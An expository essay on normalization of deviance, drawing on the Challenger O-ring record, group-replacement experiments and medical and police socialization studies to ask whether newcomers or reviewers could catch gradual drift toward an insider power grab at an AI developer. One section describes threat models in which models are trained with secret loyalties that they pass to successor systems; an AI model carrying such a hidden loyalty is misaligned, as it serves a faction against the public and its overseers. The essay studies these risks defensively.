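# Newcomers, outside reviewers and rotation as checks on normalized practice at AI developers

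## How accepted practice hides problems, and who might still see them

Normalization of deviance happens when a group comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal, usually because nothing bad has followed yet. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA kept flying the Space Shuttle with a known fault in its booster rockets until the fault destroyed Challenger. In *System Effects*, Vaughan sees a similar gradual process in doping in professional sport, the abuse of prisoners by US forces in Iraq and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

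People who are used to a practice have trouble seeing that it has drifted. An obvious remedy is to bring in someone who isn't used to it. That might be a new employee, an outside reviewer such as an auditor or inspector, or, under a rotation system, the replacement for a reviewer whose fixed term has ended. Many industries rely on at least one of these checks. Whether they work matters to people who fear that the leaders of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) could gather illegitimate power through steps that staff had learned to accept.

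### The O-ring record

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint and a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected gas to touch the O-rings, so the original standard allowed no erosion.

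The first departure came on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that ran the booster project, didn't assign the damage a tracking number, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. When flight 41-B came back in February 1984 with damage in two joints, the reviewers this time used a numerical limit. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. The program accepted erosion on the basis of that margin of about five percent and continued flying.

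Flight 51-C launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring, the backup. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B failed to seal. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the ring behind it eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems that the program must resolve or explain before it flies. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row, according to the Presidential Commission.

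Challenger lifted off in 36°F air on January 28, 1986, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

At a hearing Mulloy agreed with the Commission member Robert Hotz that nobody had anticipated erosion and that its appearance was a bad sign. He also agreed when Hotz suggested that as the program's experience of erosion went up, its criteria for flight had gone up too. Asked what he meant by a "wide margin," Mulloy compared the 0.125 inches of damage that a ring had survived in a test with the 0.053 inches from 1981, a factor of more than two. Alton Keel of the Commission pointed out that the argument in the flight reviews had actually compared 0.090 inches with 0.095. The same seal could look comfortable or marginal depending on which figures were compared, and neither comparison measured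 the damage against the original expectation of none. By then insiders had a normalized baseline, a level of conduct that they treated as ordinary and used to judge the next step.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette." Vaughan disagrees, which matters for anyone hoping that outsiders will catch such problems. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she started from the Commission's picture of managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, and abandoned it in the thirteenth month of work. She found that the waivers were signed documents that followed an extra engineering review. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the charts for components all over the shuttle, because a procedure written before the first launch told engineers to decide whether leftover risks were acceptable. The files showed that,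 launch after launch, engineers identified damage as a sign of possible danger, analyzed it, and redefined it as an acceptable risk. The first acceptance set a numerical engineering standard, and a safe landing turned that standard into a precedent. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment," and classes it as mistake rather than misconduct.

The pattern of the evidence also made it easy to discount. A flight with damage would be followed by several without any, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, even that was reassuring, because the machine was behaving as predicted.

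Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that people inside an organization can come to find normal what outsiders regard as deviant. This supports outside review less than it seems to, because most of the outsiders she has in mind were looking back after seven deaths and knew which of the shuttle's thousands of parts had failed. Outsiders also misread some of what they saw; by Vaughan's account, members of the Commission took "waive" to mean something close to "ignore." And if she is right that the paperwork was in order, a reviewer who compared NASA's conduct with its current procedures would have found little to object to. Comparing that conduct with the 1970s expectation that no gas would reach the rings reveals the drift.

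### What an insider power grab would be

An insider power grab is an attempt by an organization's own leaders or staff to use its AI systems to gain illegitimate power over a government or a wider society. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out the concern in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power has always required many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

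The paper describes several ways this could happen. A leader might openly have AI systems built to be loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law or the institution. Someone might train a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a few people at a developer might keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy or weapons design while nobody else had anything comparable.

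The conditions for planting a hidden loyalty in a model can develop without any instruction that an employee would recognize as sinister. Suppose a developer lets its chief executive's team use an internal model without the usual logging, because the team handles confidential deals. Nothing goes wrong. Some months later, the team asks for a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The security staff compare this request with the existing logging exemption, when it would be more useful to compare it with the old rule that everyone's use is logged. Then, under deadline pressure, the company approves a change to the training data with one signature instead of the two it used to require. Each step has a business reason and differs only slightly from the one before. By the time somebody could use these exceptions to plant a hidden loyalty, the missing log and the missing signature would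 both be normal practice at the company.

The comparison with NASA is imperfect. Nobody at NASA wanted the seal to fail, but in a power grab at least one person wants the outcome and may choose steps that each look ordinary. The staff around that person could still be making the same kind of mistake NASA made. They would also have less evidence to judge by, because they can't measure unaccountable control the way engineers can measure erosion in thousandths of an inch.

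### Two reference points

To see that a practice has drifted, someone has to compare it with a reference point, which may be a rule, how the practice used to be done, or the custom of another workplace. Newcomers know the customs of the places they came from, but they don't remember how this organization used to behave.

In the O-ring case, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, brought a standard from another field. He was a hydraulics engineer by profession, and hydraulics engineers take great care to protect their seals. He told the Presidential Commission that people in solid rocketry had a different attitude to O-rings when he arrived, about 25 years earlier, and that he still thought seals should never be exposed to the heat of a rocket motor. This is one man's testimony after the event, but it suggests that a norm from elsewhere can survive for decades. He also said the attitude he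 objected to was universal in the solid rocket industry. If so, Thiokol needed someone from a different trade to question it, because a hire from a competitor would have shared it.

Turnover can also do harm, because newcomers don't remember earlier conditions. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation began, the stocks had shrunk further, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. The profession lost its baseline because people retired and others replaced them, without any scientist having to grow complacent.

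Fishers show the same effect. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) reports that in the Brazilian fishing town of Arraial do Cabo, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishermen recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. Species that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait had become main targets. But about a quarter of the older men did not call the shark overexploited, so experience did not guarantee that a fisherman would recognize the problem.

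An engineer who joined the booster project in early 1985 would have been in the same position as the beginners, learning the 0.090-inch limit as an established part of the job. Mulloy took over in November 1982, a year after the first erosion, and testified that nobody anticipated any erosion when he arrived. The one flight that had shown erosion by then was missing from Marshall's tracking system.

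Vaughan is therefore cautious about relying on new people. Some take over without questioning the status quo. Others object at first because they have "fresh eyes," then go along once they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here" (studies of medical students and police recruits can help show how quickly). After the Challenger accident in 1986, the NASA managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven, after years of accepting foam debris from the fuel tank much as it had accepted erosion. Vaughan's explanation is that the budget and schedule pressures remained after the managers left, as did the safety office's dependence on the programs it oversaw. NASA changed many things at once after Challenger, so the case cannot isolate the effect of replacing managers,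 but it is evidence against the idea that new people are enough.

Written records can supply the history that a newcomer lacks. Vaughan, who had never worked at NASA, reconstructed almost a decade of its decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. An outside reviewer with similar access and time could recover the old baseline, but few reviewers have either.

### Four steps from noticing to response

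Even with a sound reference point, a newcomer or reviewer can correct a practice only by noticing it, judging it wrong, reporting it to someone who can act, and getting a response that changes it. The O-ring record contains failures at all four steps. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about a quarter of the time. In practice the steps affect one another, since someone who expects no response has less reason to report.

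Senior officials could notice only what reached them. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature had shrunk by the top review to a single chart that omitted it. According to Vaughan, NASA's external safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely. More visits would not fully solve this if an inspector's attention fades on returning to the same site. What people notice also depends on which cases they compare. On the night before the launch, managers looked at temperature only for the damaged flights and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and counted three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or warmer, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

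Knowing the facts did not lead managers to judge that something was wrong. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every previous case of erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that this history was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch.

By December 1985, Ebeling was telling fellow members of Thiokol's seal task force that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When a Commission member asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

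Warnings that reached the right people could still fail to alarm them. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president of engineering in writing that a joint failure would be a catastrophe costing human life. The Commission saw this as an unmistakable alarm. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official category of failure at NASA, that more than 700 shuttle parts shared the boosters' ranking, and that the word had lost its force through repeated use. Staff who wanted to tell each other they were really worried spoke of having "a bad day."

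In February 1979, before the shuttle had ever flown, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, took the joint data to two O-ring manufacturers. They were outsiders with relevant expertise and no benefit of hindsight. Officials at one said the gap was larger than any they had seen, and their first thought was that NASA should consider a different type of seal. Ray reported this in writing to his superiors, but the design stayed the same, and the Presidential Commission found no record that anyone had told Thiokol about the visits.

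Thiokol responded to Boisjoly's warning within three weeks by announcing a task force, but other departments kept delaying its work, and in October Ebeling opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" The shuttle kept flying in the meantime. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, testified that he did so because he was asked to. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later told the Commission that this entry was an error.

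## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one by one

Psychologists in a laboratory can change the people in a group and keep everything else the same, which was not possible at NASA after Challenger. They introduce a false standard to a small group, replace the members one at a time with people who have never heard of it, and see how long it lasts. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, call this the replacement method and count each replacement as one generation.

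### A false norm that outlived its founders

The best-known of these experiments relies on the autokinetic effect. A person who stares at a single still point of light in a dark room sees it wander. Forsyth, in *Autokinetic Effect*, attributes this partly to tiny eye movements. The visual system normally corrects for them, but it can't without surroundings to compare the light with. Nobody in the room can check an estimate of how far the light moved, so other people's estimates have a lot of influence.

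The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used the illusion to study norms. For *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), he had 19 people each judge 100 times, alone, how far the light seemed to move. Their median estimates ranged from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. People who judged aloud in a group gradually converged on a common estimate, and according to Forsyth they still relied on it when they later judged alone. Comments from someone in authority could also shift estimates. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), Sherif reports that people whose estimates centered on about three inches raised them to five or six after the experimenter said they were underestimating.

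These people might have been going along out of politeness, with no change in what they saw. In *Conformity-deviation, norms, and group relations*, Sherif describes an experiment with W. R. Hood meant to rule this out. While waiting for a turn, each participant overheard a stranger make 20 estimates of how far the light moved, then judged alone. Some overheard figures of 1 to 5 inches and others 6 to 10, and their own estimates leaned toward the range they had heard. When the experimenters asked afterward how far the light had usually moved, people gave answers in line with their own earlier estimates, so they seem to have believed what they reported. This is a problem for any check that depends on newcomers, because people whose perception has shifted have no private disagreement to raise later.

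Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell added turnover in 1961. As Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) describe in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, most members of the first group were confederates who announced exaggerated estimates, and the genuine participants went along. The experimenters replaced the confederates one by one with new participants, then replaced the earlier participants too. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the exaggeration remained detectable for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. By then, some of the people passing it on had never met a confederate. After that, estimates returned to the level of groups with no planted norm.

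So turnover did correct the error, though slowly and without anyone trying to. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, because individuals keep moving back toward what they would naturally perceive. That is reassuring only where people have a natural perception to return to, and nobody has an inborn sense of how much O-ring erosion is too much.

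Many accepted practices are also less arbitrary than an inflated guess, because they save somebody time or trouble. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan later started groups with different strategies for a shared task. Successive members kept an effective strategy for generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. An organization's shortcuts probably resemble the strategy that lasted.

Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif (1976) varied how arbitrary the planted norm was, meaning how far it was from what people report without prompting. The more arbitrary norm faded faster. An earlier experiment by Whittaker, which Sherif summarizes, suggests why. Whittaker recorded the largest estimate each person made alone, then paired them with a confederate who gave higher estimates. A confederate whose estimates started one inch above that maximum shifted people's judgments. One who started at twice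 the maximum had a smaller effect, and those who started at eight or twelve times the maximum had no significant effect.

If real practices follow this pattern, turnover is best at removing the deviations that were easiest to spot anyway. A practice that differs only slightly from what a newcomer has seen elsewhere is more likely to survive, which would help anyone trying to accumulate control in small steps.

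### When the group is an organization

The participants in the Jacobs and Campbell experiment were strangers in a dark room, with no job titles and no reason to think their group had existed before that morning. In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment but presented the setting to some participants as an organization in which people held offices. Mesoudi and Whiten report that groups whose instructions emphasized the organization passed on the false norm significantly more faithfully.

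*Institutional Theories of Organization* (Zucker, 1987) gives a more general account. Formal routines and roles continue after people leave, so members come to treat them as facts about the place rather than somebody's opinion. Newcomers pick them up easily, nobody has to keep justifying them, and they are hard to change. For example, an employee who hears "the release manager signs these off alone" learns a rule about a role, but might ask more questions on hearing that a particular colleague prefers to work without a second signature.

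But this may not be the only reason the norm lasted longer. Zucker lists an information differential among the competing interpretations of such results, meaning that people may defer because they think others know more. Nobody in the dark room knew more, but in a real workplace the people already there usually do. A newcomer is therefore often right to defer to them, and has trouble recognizing the cases where deferring is a mistake.

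Zucker also argues that punishing people for ignoring a norm tends to weaken it, because the punishment implies that there was an attractive alternative. For example, a manager who threatens new staff to make them skip a safeguard also alerts them to the safeguard. The practices that last longest may therefore be those that nobody needs to enforce.

### What the old members told the new ones

Baum and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that recorded what members said to each newcomer. Groups of four students at the University of California, Davis, solved anagrams for money and had to agree each time whether to choose one printed on a red card or a blue card. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes the experimenter replaced the longest-serving member,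 for 10 to 15 generations.

An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8.3 with a two-minute wait and 6.25 with a three-minute wait. Solving times varied so much that the groups had difficulty telling which color paid more. With the three-minute wait, where the difference was largest, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute wait, most groups came to favor red, though two later strongly favored blue for a while. With the one-minute wait, the groups had only a weak and unstable preference for blue.

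Members always instructed newcomers, usually as soon as they sat down. Most of the instructions were accurate, but the researchers also counted what they called myths, such as the claim that the wait lasted five minutes, and coercion, such as "Just choose red." Accurate instructions were about eight times as common as myths, which were about eight times as common as coercion. Myths made up 10 percent of the rules newcomers heard in the two- and three-minute sessions and 4 percent in the one-minute sessions, where the groups' habits were weakest.

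Baum and colleagues suspect that members exaggerated to get newcomers to comply sooner. Every choice needed unanimous agreement, so a hesitant newcomer cost everybody money. But the researchers didn't record whether newcomers resisted, so they can't say whether the myths worked. Still, the traditions mostly continued even though every newcomer had a veto. In most sessions the tradition was the better-paying choice, so agreeing was usually sensible.

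Two pilot groups had a worse tradition. They chose only blue, although it brought a two-minute wait and red would have paid more. When the experimenter eventually made them take some red cards, they usually failed to notice that no wait followed, and went straight back to blue without comparing the two colors. Two pilot groups are thin evidence, but they suggest that exposing people to better facts may not be enough for an outside intervention to work.

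When a group did learn the correct rule, it was usually because one person guessed the length of the wait and worked out what it cost. At least half the participants wore watches, but few tried to time anything. Being new was evidently not enough for a group to find the rule, since everyone had joined within the past hour. Talking about strategy helped groups change their choices, but toward the worse option as well as the better one.

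Advice from predecessors may do more to preserve a convention than knowledge of what they did. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment in which Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had successive pairs play a game where both players earned money only if they made the same choice. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors settled into long-lasting conventions. Choices kept fluctuating among pairs who saw the full history of earlier choices and payoffs but received no advice. A newcomer might therefore be less likely to absorb the local view if they read the record before hearing a colleague explain it. However, the players were rewarded for matching, so they had more reason to follow advice than a newcomer judging whether a practice is safe.

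Moving people between groups doesn't guarantee new ideas either. In a 1955 experiment by the sociologists Rose and Felton, people interpreted ink blots in groups, and some groups regularly exchanged members. The groups that kept the same members produced significantly more novel interpretations. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that people who moved could repeat interpretations from their last group. An auditor who rotates between clients could do the same.

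### How quickly turnover could wear a norm down

The simple model below illustrates why a false norm can outlast the people who started it. Its numbers don't come from any of these experiments.

Suppose a group of *k* people overestimates something, and call the average overestimate the excess. A newcomer replaces a member whose overestimate equals the excess, and adopts a fraction *a* of it. The other *k* − 1 members don't change their estimates, so each replacement multiplies the excess by (*k* − 1 + *a*)/*k*.

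In a group of four whose newcomers adopt 80 percent of the excess, each replacement multiplies the excess by 3.8/4, or 0.95, so halving it takes 14 replacements. If newcomers adopt only 50 percent, the multiplier is 0.875 and halving it takes 6 replacements. If they adopt all of the excess, turnover has no effect.

How long the norm lasts depends heavily on who leaves. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the longest-serving member always left, and in a group with a fading norm that person tends to have the largest excess. Under that rule, with each newcomer copying the three people who remain, the excess halves after 8 replacements instead of 14 when *a* is 0.8, and after 4 instead of 6 when *a* is 0.5. After four replacements none of the founders is left, but the group still has about 70 percent of the original excess in the first case and 36 percent in the second. In a real organization,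 the people who dislike a practice could be the first to quit. The leavers would then have a smaller excess than average, and the norm would last longer.

The model also treats the people who stay as unchanging, but Jacobs and Campbell's participants did change. In the version where the leaver held the average and newcomers adopt 80 percent, halving the excess takes 14 replacements. It takes only 6 if each of the three remaining members loses a tenth of their excess between replacements. But if each uneventful month makes those three a little bolder, and their excess grows by more than about 7 percent between replacements, the group's average excess rises despite the newcomers. This case is closer to normalization of deviance, and closer still to an organization where a leader is pushing people in that direction.

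Larger groups need many more replacements. In a group of a hundred whose newcomers adopt 80 percent of the excess, halving it would take 347 replacements, or about 17 years if a fifth of the group leaves each year. This calculation assumes that everyone has equal influence, but a new chief executive can change a practice in a week and a new analyst usually can't. It also assumes that *a*, the share newcomers adopt, stays constant. Whittaker's results suggest that *a* falls when the group's standard is far from what the newcomer already believes, and Zucker's suggest that it rises inside an organization. Studies of medical students and police recruits are a better guide to the size of *a* at work than experiments in which people estimate how far a light moves.

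### From a point of light to right and wrong

Laboratory subjects have no convictions about how far a dot should move, but someone who joins a company may already have firm views about falsified records or unsupervised access. There are good reasons to expect such a person to resist more. Sherif reports an experiment in which James Thrasher varied the ambiguity of a visual display. When the display offered stable cues, neither friends nor strangers significantly influenced each other's judgments. When it was most ambiguous, whether the other person was a friend mattered a good deal.

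Commitment has a similar effect. Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, argues that the more involved people are in an issue, the more positions they reject outright and the harder they are to persuade. In a study by Sarup, people sorted 50 statements by how favorable each statement was to a group they identified with. Highly active members used an average of 3 categories, and inactive members 4.6. Robert Ebeling's long-held attitude to rocket seals looks like a commitment of this kind.

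Strong commitments can also work against the newcomer, because the existing members have them too. Sherif found that groups tolerate a narrower range of behavior on matters they consider vital, and narrower still when they feel under threat. At the height of the conflict in Sherif's experiments with competing groups, members saw even a slightly kind word about the other side as almost treasonous. A newcomer who objects to how the office orders its supplies will probably get a hearing, but colleagues are least tolerant of objections to something they think the company's survival depends on.

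Moral judgments can also shift without pressure or persuasion. In a 1957 study that Sherif describes, Cohen had pairs of people agree on how undesirable various acts were. At first they rated only moderate misdeeds, such as fishing without a license. Cohen then had some pairs also rate much worse acts, such as kidnapping a baby for ransom. Those pairs now rated the moderate misdeeds as less bad than before, and the difference persisted when each person later rated the acts alone.

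The participants may only have been making room on the rating scale. Someone can move unlicensed fishing up a few points to leave space for kidnapping and still think the fishing is as wrong as before. Even so, organizations act on relative judgments like these whenever they decide which problems deserve attention. A new employee at an AI developer who spends the first month hearing about engineered pandemics could easily come to see a missing access log as minor.

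An outside standard can shift settled judgments, at least for a while. In a 1955 experiment that Sherif recounts, Norman Walter let people settle into their own way of judging the light, then casually mentioned a figure from students at a prestigious university. Their estimates moved significantly toward it and became more consistent. A few days later, Walter quoted a figure in the opposite direction from an equally respected university. The estimates returned roughly to where they had started and became more erratic. When Walter then said that both reports were probably mistaken, the estimates scattered so widely that people no longer had a stable standard.

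## Medical students and police recruits in their first years

Medical students arrive with views about how doctors should treat patients, and police recruits arrive with views about how hard an officer should work. Researchers have surveyed both groups in their first months on the job, and the results give some idea of how long an outsider's view lasts in a workplace.

A newcomer can stop being useful as a check by coming to see a practice as normal, or by keeping quiet while still thinking it's wrong. A confidential survey could bring out concerns only in the second case, because a newcomer who no longer sees a problem has nothing to report.

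### Ethical erosion on the wards

*Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) reports an anonymous survey mailed in 1992–93 to all 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Students at this stage work in hospital teams as junior members, called clinical clerks. Of the 665 who replied, 61 percent had witnessed what they believed was unethical behavior by other team members, and more than half of these witnesses felt like accomplices. Among all respondents, 58 percent had done something they themselves believed was unethical, 52 percent had misled a patient, and 62 percent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared.

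Only 36 percent of the students replied, which leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the others felt any erosion, the true figure would be 22 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 86 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but students who felt guilty may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest.

The survey mostly detects students who still notice that their standards have slipped, because they can report losing a principle only if they remember holding it. Sixty-seven percent had felt bad or guilty about something they did as clerks. A student whose standards had changed completely might report no erosion. Some of the students surveyed may have been like this. Eighty percent had misled a patient, done something they thought unethical, or both, and 58 percent reported an act they thought unethical. The other 22 percent had therefore misled a patient without reporting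 any such act. Some of them may have had a good reason, such as sparing a frightened patient, while others may have stopped counting it as wrong.

### Before and after the first year

Feudtner and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't measure how individual students changed. *Erosion of Digital Professionalism During Medical Students' Core Clinical Clerkships* (Mostaghimi, Olszewski and colleagues, 2017) reports two surveys of one class at a Boston teaching hospital, one just before its clerkship year and one at the end. The students rated 35 uses of technology as professional or unprofessional. Forty-nine answered the first time and 42 the second.

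Before the year began, 48 of the 49 students thought it unprofessional to open the medical record of a patient outside their care without being told to. At the end of the year, only 23 of the 38 who answered thought so (61 percent, though the article's text gives 71 percent). By then 19 students had seen somebody do it, and 13 of those 19 had done it themselves. None of the others had. Snooping in records violates US privacy law, and a school may dismiss a student for a first offense.

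Students' judgments also shifted on behavior that none of them admitted to. At first, every student thought it unprofessional to ignore a page from a nurse, but a year later 82 percent did. Half had seen someone ignore a page, and none said they had done it themselves. If those answers are honest, people's standards can slip just from watching others, even when they have no conduct of their own to excuse.

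This is the clearest evidence here of people ceasing to recognize a wrong, but it comes from one small class. The researchers didn't link each student's two sets of answers, so they can't tell which students changed. When they filled in the missing answers using cautious assumptions, many of the changes lost statistical significance, although the ones about patient records and nurses' pages did not. The students had also attended a session on digital professionalism just before the first survey, which may have made their first answers stricter than usual.

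Some of the change may have been reasonable. Students can learn from the records of patients they never treat, and Mostaghimi and colleagues discuss this as a real dilemma. A newcomer's first reaction isn't always right, and during a year on the wards students can correct a rule that was too simple as well as become lax about a good one.

In Chicago, by contrast, more new doctors took part in certain unprofessional behaviors by the end of their first year, but their ratings of most behaviors as professional or unprofessional did not change. *Changes in perception of and participation in unprofessional behaviors during internship* (Arora, Wayne and colleagues, 2010) surveyed interns at three hospital training programs before and after that year. The share who had "blocked" admissions, or resisted taking a new patient, rose from 12 to 41 percent. The share who had described a test as urgent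 to speed it up, when it wasn't, rose from 40 to 60 percent, and the share who had handed over patients by phone rose from 20 to 42 percent. Participation in the most serious behaviors, such as fraud, did not change.

So on the whole, these interns more often did things they still considered unprofessional. One explanation for the difference from Boston is that the interns' opinions may have changed during their earlier clerkships. Two in five had misrepresented a test before the internship started. The stable rate of fraud also suggests that a year of taking shortcuts doesn't inevitably lead to worse misconduct.

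### Six months in a police department

John Van Maanen, then a doctoral student, negotiated with more than twenty American police departments for over a year before one, which he called Union City, let him in. *Police Socialization* (Van Maanen, 1972), the working paper that was the basis for a well-known 1975 article, reports on 136 recruits in four classes. He gave each class five questionnaires at monthly intervals and compared the answers with those of 42 patrolmen who had two years' experience. He also joined one class as a recruit, then spent about three months in the back seat of patrol cars.

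Recruits spent twelve weeks at the academy and six weeks on the street with an experienced patrolman called a Field Training Officer. The classes were at different stages when the study began, so Van Maanen combined data from overlapping groups to cover the first seven months. He discarded the data from the eighth and ninth months because too few recruits replied.

By the sixth month, after only about two months as regular patrolmen, the recruits had begun to share their experienced colleagues' attitudes toward the job. But the veterans were still less motivated than the recruits had been at any point.

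Van Maanen measured motivation as the belief that working especially hard would bring rewards, multiplied by how much the recruit valued those rewards. The belief fell sharply, but recruits valued the rewards about as much as before. They still wanted approval from the department, their sergeant and their colleagues, but they had learned that extra effort wouldn't earn it.

Among police recruits who had just joined, the more motivated tended to get better ratings from their sergeants (a correlation of 0.36). By the seventh month, the less motivated tended to get better ratings (−0.41), though this figure comes from only 32 recruits. Academy rankings had almost no relation to the sergeants' ratings, and one veteran advised recruits to forget everything they had learned at the academy.

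None of these questionnaires covered misconduct. They show how quickly newcomers adopt an outlook, but they are weak evidence that recruits stop recognizing a false report or a beating as misconduct just as quickly. Van Maanen's observations are more relevant to silence about misconduct. At the academy, classmates protected one another from a harsh training staff, and a recruit could count on their support only if he accepted a "no rat" rule. Before their first shift with a veteran, recruits were already learning not to report one another.

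Two smaller findings bear on the popular remedies of hiring from different backgrounds and retraining. Recruits with military experience started out with more favorable attitudes, but the difference disappeared within months, and by the end no feature of a recruit's background predicted his attitudes. The recruits were fairly alike to begin with, so this doesn't show that hiring from very different backgrounds would fail. Some classes went back to the academy after their time on the street, but Van Maanen saw little sign that this revived their earlier attitudes, and most of the men were counting the days until they could leave.

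### How colleagues bring a newcomer round

Seniors grade medical students and rate police recruits, so those who object risk a poor evaluation. In the Pennsylvania survey, students who had behaved unethically for fear of a poor evaluation had 2.25 times the odds of reporting that their principles had eroded. The figure was 1.78 for those who had done so to fit in with the team. Odds exaggerate the difference in likelihood. If 55 percent of other students reported erosion, 2.25 times the odds would mean that 73 percent of the first group did. It is unclear which caused which, because students who already felt compromised might give in more easily.

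Newcomers also learn the job and its shortcuts from the same people. *Work Group Norms and Newcomer Socialization* (Shank, 2024) describes how Van Maanen's recruits learned appropriate attitudes in formal training but working habits from serving officers. A recruit can't easily tell which of a training officer's habits keep people safe and which only save paperwork. *The Corruption Curve* (Salama) describes a similar pattern at companies in Indonesia, where lower and middle managers often pay bribes to meet targets set by their superiors, and new managers learn that this is how the work is done.

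Newcomers learn more easily in small steps. *Normalization*, an account of how organizations get newcomers to treat extraordinary work as ordinary, lists gradual exposure among the methods, along with routine and a close-knit group that supplies its own explanations. The Chicago interns partly fit this account, since the practices that spread were minor. But none of these surveys tracks individuals from a small compromise to a large one, so the idea that the first leads to the second is plausible but untested here.

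Colleagues then justify the practice to newcomers. The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed in 2003 that corruption becomes normal through three mutually reinforcing processes. It becomes routine, people find justifications for it, and newcomers learn both. In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand gives the example of a pharmacy chain that had about a tenth of its claims wrongly rejected by Medicare, the US health insurance program. Instead of disputing the rejections, an official had staff submit every tenth claim twice, reasoning that the company was only recovering what it was owed. The practice continued long after the official left. A clerk who typed in the duplicates had no idea why, and even with fresh eyes she could not have noticed the fraud, because she saw only one step of it.

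In Ashforth and Anand's account, veterans encourage newcomers to blame any doubts on their own naivety, which is hard to resist because newcomers really are naive about many things. Colleagues praise those who go along as loyal or "with-it." Those who don't may first hear comments meant to bring them into line, and later face insults or ostracism meant to make them quit. Aizawa (2019) sums this up in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?* by saying that organizations co-opt the very newcomers who would otherwise be aware of the corruption. The theory explains how a practice could outlive the people who started it, as planted norms did in the laboratory, but not how often this happens or how long it takes.

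Whether people get used to a practice seems to depend on whether they can justify it. In *Professionalism dilemmas, moral distress and the healthcare student*, Monrouxe, Rees and colleagues surveyed 2,397 medical students and 1,399 students of nursing, pharmacy, dentistry and physiotherapy in the UK. They asked how often students had met various ethical problems in the past year and how much distress these had caused. Medical students who had often met problems they could justify as learning reported less distress. More than half had examined or treated a patient without valid consent because a clinical teacher asked them to. But when students saw no justification, those with more exposure reported more distress.

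The survey can't show whether any individual's distress rose or fell, and perhaps only 6 percent of the medical students invited took part. Still, the pattern fits Ashforth and Anand's emphasis on justifications. If it holds, newcomers would find it hardest to keep recognizing what is wrong with practices that have a respectable purpose. An AI developer gives new staff such a purpose when it exempts its chief executive's team from logging in order to protect confidential deals.

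### Noticing and staying silent

Moral distress is the researchers' term for knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, so a person who reports it has noticed that something is wrong. Francci, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Moral distress arising from professionalism dilemmas among medical interns*, asked 160 final-stage medical students in Brazil about 57 situations. When students had experienced a situation, they reported at least mild distress about four times in five. The researchers found no difference between fifth- and sixth-year students, but this is only weak evidence that people don't become numb, because the two groups were a single year apart at one school and some students' total scores exceed 228, the highest total that 57 ratings on a four-point scale could produce.

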